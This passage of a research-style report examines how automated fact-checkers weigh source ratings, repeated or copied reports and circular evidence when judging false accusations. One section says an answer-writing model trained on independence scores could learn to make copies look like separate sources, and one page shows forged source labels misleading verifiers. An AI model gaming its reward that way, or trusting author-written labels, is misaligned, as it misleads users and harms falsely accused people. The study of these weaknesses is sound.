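The researchers chose these numbers as reasonable for health information. They did not learn them from data and do not claim they are the best. The table fits accusations poorly, because peer-reviewed research ranks first but seldom reports who committed a theft, and a court judgment would presumably share the "government" prior with a ministry's press release.

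The researchers tested the formula with ten queries on a collection of 120 health documents. The share of the top five results that matched the query's topic, which measures relevance rather than truth, rose from 48% to 72%. To test for falsehoods, the researchers had included ten documents with misleading medical claims written to resemble the queries. On average, 1.6 of the top five results were misleading without the priors and 1.4 with them, but for two of the ten queries, more of the results were misleading with the priors.

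Even this small gain came under favourable conditions, because all ten documents were labelled low-trust. Misleading documents were harder to suppress when their trust labels were falsely high.

A sensitivity test on four of the queries varied the gap between the highest and lowest priors. Without priors, 50% of the top results were relevant. This rose to 55% with a gap of 0.25 and 80% with the table's gap of 0.65, then stayed at 80% with a gap of 0.89. The exact numbers may therefore matter less than a clear gap between trusted and distrusted types of source, but four queries are few, and the test cannot show whether 0.75 is the right prior for a newspaper.

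The researchers also let the priors change after each query, using the known correct results as feedback. The government prior rose from 0.90 to 0.995, but the blog prior stayed at 0.50 because the system updates only the source types that reach the top five. A source type with a low initial prior may never reach the top five often enough for its prior to rise.

### A false accusation, reranked

Suppose a search on the false claim "Mara Lindt was convicted of theft" finds three pages. The first is Lindt's newspaper report on Paul Ost's trial, which mentions her only in the byline. The second is the court record of Ost's conviction. The third is a post on a local blog that had confused the two and now correctly identifies Ost as the thief and Lindt as the reporter. The similarities below are invented, and the priors come from the table above.

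| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report with Lindt's byline | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.615 |
| Court record naming Ost | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Blog's correction | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The correction would rank first on similarity alone, but the priors move it to last and put the newspaper report first. The court record has the highest prior of the three but the lowest similarity, because it does not contain Lindt's name. It would need a similarity above 0.68 to rank above the newspaper report.

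The three pages together give the verifier enough information to reject the claim, but if it reads only the first, its verdict depends on whether it recognises a byline. The prior reliability assigned to the newspaper doesn't help here, because every sentence in the article is true.

Adding the two numbers would not change the order of the three pages. *RAVE* (2025), a program that determines whether a claim can be checked, uses a weighted sum of relevance and credibility. With equal weights, the pages would score 0.785, 0.75 and 0.70.

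The formula does help against a forum post that flatly calls Lindt a convicted thief. With a similarity of 0.95 and the prior for user-generated content, the post scores 0.38 and ranks below all three pages. Weighting therefore helps with unreliable sources but not with misreadings of reliable ones. In most of the published cases the error was a misreading, and a higher prior for newspapers would only have ranked Martin Bernklau's accurate court reports higher.

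### Where the information does most good

In 2020 a report spread that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search for the claim returns conflicting pages, including one from the BBC and one from Iran's Mehr News Agency. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims on which GPT-4 found web pages on both sides, and used them to compare all three ways of applying reliability. They took their reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run American website that reviews news outlets.

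About 80% of the claims were false, so a model could reach about 80% accuracy by rejecting everything. The table instead gives macro-F1, which counts performance on true and false claims equally. Rejecting everything would score about 44.

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Filtering out distrusted sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Reranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
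| Telling the verifier | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Filtering sources made almost no difference, reranking them made results worse, and giving the verifier their ratings helped a little. Some of that gain may not require ratings, since Llama scored 68.5 when the researchers just asked it to reason step by step.

Ge and colleagues suggest that reranking failed because a single number loses most of what a written description of a publisher contains, and because the most trusted source often doesn't have the most relevant evidence. They also warn that filtering can remove the pages that contradict a falsehood. In the Lindt example, a filter that excluded blogs would remove the only page that clears her by name.

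### The preferences a verifier already has

A verifier that sees publishers' names will favour some publishers over others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this in 13 open-weight models, using 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements. Each pair described an invented person, place, organisation or other entity and differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. Because the entities were invented and both versions were equally plausible, the models could not use prior knowledge to choose between them.

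Each model first chose between the two versions without knowing their sources. The researchers then attributed the versions to invented sources and asked again. Their measure of preference is the change in the probability of an answer:

preference = probability with sources named − probability without sources

If a model initially gives one of two nationalities a 50% probability, and 62% after a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other, the model's preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs. They presented each pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer based on its position.

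Every model preferred a statement with a named source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Repeating a statement from a less trusted source could reverse these preferences.

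This order is sensible on average but can hurt someone who is falsely accused. A private person usually answers an accusation as an individual, perhaps from an account with few followers. If a newspaper has printed the accusation, the verifier may favour the newspaper because of the labels alone. Schuster and colleagues themselves say that no ranking suits every context, and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the institutions that contradict them.

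Most of the models also rarely declined to choose. In another test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", a reasonable reply because nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict. With sources named, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of about 12% or less. The other four, three versions of Qwen2.5 and the largest Llama, gave it between 40% and 56%. A fact-checker that behaves like the first nine would seldom return "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information" when two sources disagree about a person.

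Developers cannot find out which sources a model prefers just by asking it. When the researchers asked which of two sources was more credible, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one it had shown when choosing between statements in 38 of 195 comparisons. All of these results come from short tables in English, and the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Newer models that reason before they answer may weigh sources differently.

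### Labels that anyone can write

A source label affects a model's verdict even when nobody has confirmed that the label is accurate. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Kawada and Kellis gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems and varied the stated source. All nine adopted a wrong answer more often when it was presented as a tool's output than when it came from a user. When it did come from a user, "My calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" by a median of 17.6 percentage points, although the models had no evidence that a calculator existed.

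Kawada and Kellis also prove that if a genuine message and a forged one can contain exactly the same text, a model that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. Anyone who can write that text therefore gets the extra trust. A system can fix this by establishing the origin outside the text, for example with a cryptographic tag that a separate program checks.

The experiment used arithmetic, so the size of the effect for news is unknown. But the proof applies to any label that a page's author can write. Someone who wants to smear Lindt could put "Official record of the Tarnau District Court" at the top of a web page. If the pipeline copies that heading into the prompt, the verifier may treat the page as a court record. The pipeline should instead identify the publisher from the address it fetched and mark that information as separate from the page's text.

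A verified address identifies only the website. Reader comments and advertisements on a newspaper's website come from the same address as its articles.

### Ratings and background checks for news outlets

Most systems that rate sources use ratings from other organizations. Besides Media Bias/Fact Check, the best known of these is NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), the score combines nine criteria. A site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for regularly correcting errors, 12.5 for handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The remaining points go to criteria such as disclosing who owns the site.

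Adding up a site's points for each criterion can hide whether it repeatedly publishes falsehoods, which is what matters most to an accused person. A site that does so but meets every other criterion would score 78, while a site that doesn't, but neglects corrections and uses deceptive headlines, would score 77.5. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) counts a site as untrustworthy only if it scores below 60, well below both scores.

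Different raters tend to agree on how reliable an outlet is. That paper compared NewsGuard's judgments with a list compiled from academic sources and fact-checking sites, and found an agreement of 0.84 on the 1,677 sites in both, where 1 is perfect. But agreement about outlets in general is weak evidence of whether a particular story is accurate. In Ge and colleagues' collection, Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable.

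A written description of a source can preserve details that a single score combines. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) proposed that language models write a short "background check" on each outlet, including its owners, funding, political leaning and failed fact-checks. The paper's dataset contains 6,709 such checks written by Media Bias/Fact Check's volunteers, with the ratings removed.

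The 11 researchers in Schlichtkrull's test found it easier to decide which of two conflicting sources to trust when they had a background check. They rated the difficulty at 1.95 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.88 without one. They also compared pairs of answers that GPT-4 had written from the same page, and preferred the answer with a background check on the publisher in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer without one in 26. The comparisons did not measure accuracy. When Ge and colleagues had four researchers judge 20 claims, accuracy was 49% without information about the sources and 50% with it.

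Writing the checks was harder than using them. GPT-3.5 with web search recovered 26.1% of the facts in the volunteers' versions and contradicted 6.3%. The scoring is imperfect, since the volunteers' texts scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves, but GPT-3.5 still missed most of the facts.

Newer models have barely improved on this. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) repeated the task for 200 outlets with a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents. GPT-4o mini had the best result, at 29.9%. GPT-5 mini recovered 27.8% but made fewer errors. In one check on a Boston television station, a model wrote that it had found no notable failed fact-checks, then made an unsupported accusation, adding without details that someone had cited the station for distorting facts.

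The background check itself relies on other sources, which may need checking in turn. Schlichtkrull concedes that the method can establish trust only for a reader who already trusts some sources.

### What one score per outlet misses

An outlet can be reliable on one topic but not another. Schlichtkrull gives the examples of a source that readers cannot trust on healthcare, Quebec politics or one of its own advertisers. A business newspaper with an excellent record on company results may have no reporter who understands criminal procedure, and may write "convicted" when a court has only ordered a trial.

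The type of article matters at least as much. Suppose a newspaper with a prior of 0.75 prints two stories about Lindt. One reports from the courtroom that she was convicted, and the other quotes an unnamed colleague who says she takes bribes. As an invented example, say the newspaper would print the first story in 50% of cases if it were true and 1% if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 50. For the second, the figures might be 20% and 10%, a ratio of 2. If each accusation starts with odds of 1 to 99, the first story raises the probability to about 34% and the second only to 2%, so no single prior for the newspaper can represent both stories.

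One alternative is to rate articles individually. Ad Fontes Media, another American rating company, has at least three analysts with differing political views assess each article, as *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) describes. Human analysts can't do this for every page a search might return. *ReliableRAG* (2026) has a language model score each document, and each statement extracted from it, from 0 to 10. This works best for facts the model can compare with other knowledge, such as the year Donald Duck first appeared. For an accusation against a private person, the model may have little to judge by except how convincing the text sounds.

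An outlet's score can also mislead when an article is old or has since been corrected. The rater assessed the outlet at one point in time, but the article may be years older and published under a different owner. A newspaper that promptly corrects its mistakes earns a high score for it, and that score also adds weight to an old copy of the article without the correction. A pipeline should therefore fetch the current version of a page and search separately for a correction before it relies on an accusation.

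Small and foreign outlets often have no rating at all. Media Bias/Fact Check covers about 8,000 sites, according to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), which left unrated sites out of its credibility measure. A reranker may instead give them a low default score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources 0.35, less than a blog, so a Tarnau weekly that their system failed to classify would rank below almost everything else, even if it were the only newspaper that sent a reporter to the trial.

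Automatic background checks do not fill this gap. Nichols and colleagues examined the checks for 34 local outlets by hand, and 71% of these checks received at most 1 point out of 3 for informativeness. One check mentioned that a Tennessee newspaper had no public record of failed fact-checks, which is weak evidence of reliability if fact-checkers seldom look at local newspapers. The researchers also warn that web coverage is uneven across regions and languages.

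People also disagree about who should set the ratings. NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies since 2023. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, written for a conservative American news site, objects that the company rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American outlets. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) takes the company's side and treats its ratings as protected opinion. NewsGuard is now in court with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In October 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to block a condition the FTC had attached to a merger of two advertising groups, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). A developer who builds such ratings into a pipeline adopts one side's judgment, and users may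 never learn whose judgment it is.

For damaging claims, the evidence favours leaving source ratings out of the search ranking and giving them to the verifier as a short description, along with the article's date and type. The pipeline should also pass on any correction or denial it finds, whatever the publisher's rating. The verifier would then see both the blog post about Lindt and the court record, which could confirm that the blogger was right about Ost.

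## Do several sources that agree confirm a claim?

The blog post and the court record in the last example agree that Paul Ost was the thief. They count as two sources if the blogger sat through the trial, but as only one if the blogger just retold the court record. The checker might not be able to tell from the post which of these happened.

When newsrooms ask for two sources, they mean sources that gathered their information separately. A pipeline that counts pages can treat two pages that repeat the same mistake as two sources.

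### Three reports, or one report three times

Suppose three newspapers report that a court convicted Mara Lindt, the reporter, of theft. The accusation starts with odds of 1 to 99, and each newspaper is five times as likely to print the story if it is true as if it is false. If each newspaper investigated the story separately, the likelihood ratios multiply:

1/99 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99, or about 56%

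Now suppose the second and third newspapers simply reprinted the first one's story. Once that story existed, they would have printed it whether or not it was true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds stay at 5 to 99, or about 5%.

The mistake grows quickly with the number of copies. A checker that treated ten copies as independent would put the odds in favor of the claim at more than 98,000 to 1, although the evidence still supports only a 5% chance that it is true.

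Many reports are only partly independent. Two journalists may attend the same hearing and misunderstand the same remark, but each may also notice something the other missed. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models this with a correlation between the reports' errors. At 0, knowing that one report is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is. At 1, the reports are always right or wrong together. The table applies the paper's formula to the Lindt example, assuming that each newspaper is right five times out of six.

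| Correlation between the three reports | Probability that the accusation is true |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 56% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 7% |
| 1 (copies) | 5% |

Even a modest correlation between the reports removes most of the benefit of having three. Showing that the newspapers did not copy one another word for word is therefore not enough to confirm a damaging claim.

### How much news is copied

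Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for near-copies among 200,000 English-language news articles from 6,877 outlets. Their program broke the opening of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked articles from different outlets that shared enough of them. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most groups of copies involved two outlets, but 165 groups involved 11 to 50.

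The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection it came from and the other copy was often missing. The articles date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots made it easy to reword a story, so the share may have changed since.

To find out why the texts matched, the researchers examined 150 of the linked pairs:

- 52 were the same news agency story.
- 40 came from newspapers with the same owner.
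- 22 were other licensed material, such as syndicated columns.
- 8 reproduced the same press release or statement.
- 1 was an article that another site had republished.
- 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages and report templates.

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs, including some unlinked ones, without seeing the drafts. They agreed every time on whether one text depended on the other or on a common source. They sometimes disagreed about the reason, for example when newspapers with a shared owner carried the same agency story.

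A checker that searches for an accusation could find it in a dozen newspapers with different names and web addresses, even though they all repeat one news agency reporter's mistake.

### Copies persuade verifiers

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models mistake copies of a claim for confirmation of it. They wrote 80 false statements about invented people, so that the models could not know the answers, and attributed them to invented news outlets. Four models judged each statement true or false. The table gives the percentage of false statements that each model judged true.

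| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten identical copies from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three reports in different words | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies under the names Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69 | 55 | 100 | 50 |
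| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three copies, with a table listing their shared origin | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the lies. The models accepted true statements about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. The copies therefore made the models more likely to accept a statement without helping them distinguish true statements from false ones.

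Allowing the models to answer "unsure" did not solve the problem. After one report, phi4 answered "unsure" for 68% of the lies and accepted 33%. After three copies of the report, it accepted 96%. In a fact-checking pipeline, this would change a correct verdict of "not enough information" to a false "supported".

The models responded to different features of the reports. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the lies when the copies came from three outlets but none when they came from one, so the number of outlet names mattered most. For phi4, both repetition and the number of outlets mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro was influenced more by different wording, although one person or program could easily have written all three versions. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% after one report to 76% after three identical copies, but that difference could be due to chance.

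Both phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer lies when the identical copies carried the names of three famous, rival news organisations, possibly because identical text from rivals is suspicious.

Telling a model that reports share a source worked only for some models. The note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every lie or gave no verdict, but it also accepted none of the true statements. Three copies should have counted as one report, which Gemini had accepted 64% of the time. Instead, the note led it to stop accepting the story at all. When it could answer "unsure", it did so every time, which is the better verdict for an unconfirmed accusation.

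Gemini 2.5 Flash has a different weakness. It accepted 93% of the lies after a single report, so removing copies can hardly help it.

Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models, and both Gemini models are old. The prompts contained only short statements, without the context and qualifications of a real article. The rates do not apply to current fact-checkers, but they show that a verifier needs testing on copies before anyone relies on its count of sources.

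### Is it the extra source or the repeated text?

Schuster and colleagues, whose 13 models generally preferred government agencies to social media users, also tested what happens when the less trusted side repeats itself. Each prompt gave one version of a fact from a government agency and a conflicting version from social media. The researchers presented the social media version in three ways:

- The same user's statement appeared twice. This moved the models towards it by an average of 30 percentage points.
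- Two users made the same statement, and the text appeared once for each of them. The shift was 34 points.
- Two users made the same statement, but the text appeared only once, with both names above it. The shift was only 6 points.

Adding a second person made little difference unless the text also appeared twice. Repeating one person's statement had almost the full effect, even though it added no source. Every model ended up favoring the repeated social media version over the government's.

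This could particularly harm someone who answers a false accusation. Lindt may issue one denial while the accusation appears on several pages. Repetition can then outweigh her denial, even if a verifier would have rated it more reliable than any one of those pages.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) likewise reports that repeated evidence can sway a model when each version is worded differently, and that openly conflicting evidence weakens the effect without removing it.

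Schuster and colleagues then gave Gemma-3-4B, a small model, additional training. One copy of the model received each conflict without repetition. A second copy received the same conflict with one statement repeated, and was trained to answer more like the first. A separate term in the training objective kept the second copy close to the original model on prompts without repetition.

This method, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, came in a comparison between a government agency and a statement with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The method also worked on types of source absent from the training.

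The remedy has only been tested on one model and on short tables of facts. It teaches the model to give repeated text less weight, but not to recognise when matching accounts come from two people who each saw the event. A model with this training might undervalue a second witness whose account closely matches the first.

### Knowing that reports overlap, and using that knowledge

Newer models can weigh overlapping evidence almost perfectly if told exactly how it overlaps. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on one another. They then compared each model's answer with the exact probability determined by these figures.

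Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did much worse. It gave three fully dependent reports from one source the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, when they should have counted as one. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the prior probability instead of updating it based on the reports.

The researchers also tried a common remedy, telling the models to count only the first report from each source. This greatly improved Haiku's answers when the reports were fully dependent but made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly and became less accurate whenever later reports contained new information. A milder note, that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm but helped Haiku much less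 with fully dependent reports.

A web checker would rarely have the figures these models received. With those figures, Opus and Sol both came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all 998 cases. When the researchers withheld the figures and described the dependence in words, Opus came that close in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable, because the exact answer depended on the withheld figures.

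A model may also recognise that two documents share an origin and then fail to use that fact. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. One claim was that the drug erenumab makes migraines less frequent. The first piece of evidence was a report on a clinical trial called STRIVE. The researchers then offered a later analysis of STRIVE and a report on a separate trial, ARISE.

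When asked which paper came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 correctly chose ARISE ten times out of ten. But when asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it counted the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation five times out of five. The same happened with two other treatments.

Two later tests gave each study an identifier and told GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial. This cut its error rate from four in five to zero in both tests, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. The tests covered only a few medical topics, and the repeated calls used the same documents. Still, the remedy suits accusations well. If three articles rely on one interview, a pipeline could label them all "interview A" and ask the verifier to count interviews instead of articles.

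False confirmation also occurs in ordinary search answers. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a Tencent search assistant. All had passed the service's own accuracy check, but 85 of them, about a third, cited several pages that traced back to the same origin, so a reader who counted the links would have overestimated the evidence.

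The researchers trained a small model to judge, among other things, whether cited pages had independent origins, then used its scores to train another model that wrote answers. The share of answers that passed the independence check rose from 31% to 62%, according to a separate judge. This is encouraging, but an answer-writing model could also learn to make copies look like separate sources. The researchers note that if all the retrieved evidence has one origin, no honest answer should pass.

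### Showing the verifier one report from each chain

Since some models ignore a warning about copies, Metales and colleagues tried removing the copies before verification. Their program groups the reports of a claim into chains and gives the verifier only the earliest report from each.

The first test simulated a model that keeps learning from news. Each true claim came from one to three independent chains, while each copied lie had one original and ten copies. Showing only one report per chain reduced the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points across the four verifiers. The share of true claims accepted fell by no more than 4.2 points on average.

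Simply counting reports was much worse. A rule that accepted any claim with at least three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer reports. Counting chains without a verifier also failed. The program catches 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance of catching all ten copies of a lie is 0.92 to the tenth power, or about 43%. In the other 57% of cases, at least one copy looks like a second source.

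The researchers had three language models each rewrite 200 articles, and the program linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals. They therefore added a test that compares the names, numbers, dates and quotations in two reports. If less than 40% of these details in the later report are new, the test classifies it as a copy. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

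The table shows the percentage of claims that the combined method accepted after the researchers inserted them into real news articles.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in copied articles | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Lies in reworded articles | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Lies in reworded articles with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
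| Lies from coordinated outlets | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True claims | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

The result for copied articles is too favourable because the researchers had used the same program to find those copies in the first place. The results for reworded articles do not have this problem. Both models also accepted fewer true claims. The drop was only 2.4 points for phi4 but 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had accepted some true claims because they were repeated.

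Human rewriting is harder to detect. When journalists based two articles on the same source, such as an agency story or an interview, the test caught only 17% of the pairs. Journalists usually add names and figures of their own, which makes the second article look independent even if the accusation in both came from one person.

The test also has a flaw that matters for accused people. It compares details without considering what the articles assert. Metales and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot distinguish a report that a minister confirmed something from one that the minister denied it. An article about Lindt's acquittal would probably repeat the names, places and sums of money from the article about the charge, so the program could treat it as a copy and show the verifier only the earlier article. A pipeline should therefore use chains to count sources, but search every report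 in a chain for denials, corrections and later outcomes before leaving any out.

### Do different search engines count as different sources?

A pipeline might look for independent evidence by sending the same query to several search engines and counting how many support the claim. Xie and Ni's description of their August 2026 system suggests this approach, and their keywords include "multi-engine retrieval", but the tested version uses one search engine, DuckDuckGo, alongside Wikipedia and the news article behind the summary. It combines everything into one set of evidence, and two language models vote on it.

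Each model rates how strongly the evidence contradicts a claim, from 0 to 1, and the system corrects the claim if the average is above 0.5. If one model rates an accusation 0.9 and the other rates it 0, the average is 0.45 and the accusation stays. If neither model has any evidence, the claim gets exactly 0.5 and also stays. For damaging claims, one high rating or a lack of evidence should be enough to withhold the text.

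The measured benefit was small. The average factuality score rose from 81 to 82 out of 100 on 100 news summaries, and from 67 to 69 on the 57 that contained an error. Three human raters saw a larger improvement in a sample of 50, from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5.

Xie and Ni present agreement among the three channels as a form of journalistic corroboration, but the system does not check whether the channels are independent. DuckDuckGo can return a copy of the article the system already has, or another newspaper's version of the same agency story. If the agency named the wrong person, both channels would support the error. Wikipedia might too, if an editor had relied on one of those newspapers.

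Adding more search engines does not by itself add independent sources. Agreement between engines mainly shows that a story is easy to find, because engines only find documents that already exist. Three engines that return the same article provide one source, and so do three engines that return different newspapers' copies of the same agency report.

Using several engines can still help, because one may have indexed a denial or a court record that another missed. The pipeline should combine their results, group pages with the same origin, and count the origins, regardless of how many engines returned them.

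Agreement between different language models needs the same caution. Xie and Ni chose models from two companies to make shared mistakes less likely, but Shao and colleagues cite research in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies. If two models misread the same byline, their agreement does not confirm that Lindt is a thief.

### When a false statement returns as its own evidence

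In circular reporting, a claim seems to be confirmed by sources that directly or indirectly rely on it. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells someone that Lindt was convicted of theft. That person mentions it on a local forum, a website uses the forum to write a profile of her, and another AI system summarises the profile. A checker that searches for the accusation now finds it on three websites, all of which lead back to the chatbot.

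Methods that look for copied text would probably miss the connection, because each writer used different words. Different wording may even make the accusation more convincing, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each version also adds a detail, such as a date or the value of the stolen goods, the test based on names and numbers becomes less reliable.

A verifier built on the same model as the chatbot may also be unusually likely to accept a web page that repeats the chatbot's error. In experiments with 12 models and eight subjects, Kawada and Kellis found that a model adopts a wrong answer from outside more readily if it already gave that answer a high probability. Its own typical mistakes were therefore more persuasive than other mistakes. Applying this result to verifiers is an inference, since the experiments covered subjects such as arithmetic and genetics and did not follow false AI answers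 onto the web and back into a model.

A pipeline can break some of these loops by tracing each page to the source it relies on. The profile relies on the forum, which relies on a chatbot or has no source. Neither adds evidence, however many sites link to it. Reports of a real conviction should trace back to a source outside the loop, such as a court record or a journalist who attended the hearing.

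Publication dates also help show whether a source is independent. If an AI answer from March contains an accusation, a page that first published the accusation in April may have taken it from that answer. A pipeline should count the page as confirmation only if the page cites evidence that does not depend on the answer. Dates are less useful when a site changes an old page without noting the change, or when nobody knows when the chatbot first made the claim.

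### Outlets that coordinate without copying

Several outlets can also agree in advance to publish the same false accusation. Each writes its own article, with different details and quotations, so there is no copied text to find, and removing copies made almost no difference. On real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of these false accusations when it was given every report and 61% when it was given one per chain, while Llama 3.2 stayed at 30%. A rule that simply required two chains accepted 99%. None of the methods for detecting dependence that Metales and colleagues tested solves this problem.

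To judge whether agreeing sources are independent, a fact-checker can look at who owns the outlets, when the articles appeared, and whether they share unusual errors. These signs may reveal a common owner or a planned campaign, but they are not proof. Competing newspapers often publish at the same time because a court has just announced a verdict, and outlets with different owners can still work together.

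A similar problem can arise without dishonesty. Three reporters may separately interview the same former colleague of Lindt's, who wrongly believes that Lindt stole from the office. Although none of the reporters has copied another, all three accusations depend on one person's mistake. Their interviews are independent evidence that the colleague made the accusation, but they are close to a single source for the theft itself.

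The checker therefore needs to record how each article's author learned of the alleged act, as well as who published the article. It can't do this from the articles alone when the source is unnamed, because three articles that cite "a former colleague" may rely on one person or three. The pipeline should count them as one source until an editor can find out how many there are. In the opening example, that would leave the accusation against Lindt at 5%.

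## How accurate are automated checkers when measured?

Researchers measure a checker by giving it claims that people have already labelled and counting how many of its verdicts match. In recent tests, the best checkers match about three quarters of the labels when they must find the evidence in a large collection, and about four fifths when they are given the right document. These averages cover claims of all kinds and do not show whether a checker errs more often by accepting false claims or by rejecting true ones.

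### Finding the evidence

AVeriTeC, a common test of the whole process, uses claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators turned each published fact-check into questions, answered them from web sources, and labelled the claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. The last label also covers claims that cherry-pick true facts. Each claim comes with a collection of web documents, many of them irrelevant, so a system has to search much as it would on the open web.

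Chen and colleagues report that published systems are 54.2% to 72.8% accurate when they retrieve their own evidence, and more than 81.6% accurate when they receive evidence chosen by human annotators. The figures come from different systems, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much poor retrieval lowers accuracy. Most of the systems also used old models. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, SkillCheck reached 76.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer open-weight model. They did not test the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may do better.

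About three in five AVeriTeC claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be about 60% accurate. The system with 76.9% accuracy scored only 47.7 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives each of the four labels equal weight. A checker can therefore have high overall accuracy and still do badly on the rarer labels, including "not enough evidence", which is often the right verdict on an accusation.

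*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separates finding evidence from reading it. Its benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, contains 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked every claim against pages from approved websites and recorded the passage they relied on. The researchers could then test a model on the same claim with no evidence, with that passage, with a longer stretch of the page around it, or with extracts from up to ten pages, including that passage. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

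| Model | No evidence | The passage | The page | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 44.4 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 46.3 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 62.2 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 48.5 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 49.0 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0 | 75.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 |

The small open models were nearly as accurate as the commercial ones when given the right passage directly. They fell behind when they had to pick it out of ten page extracts, which barely lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5. A stronger model may therefore help a pipeline most when search returns a mix of useful and useless pages. The extracts always included the right passage, so the test doesn't cover searches that fail to find it.

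### Reading the evidence

LLM-AggreFact tests whether a checker can tell if a given document supports a claim, but not whether it can find the document. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim is paired with a document and a human judgment of whether the document supports it. The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

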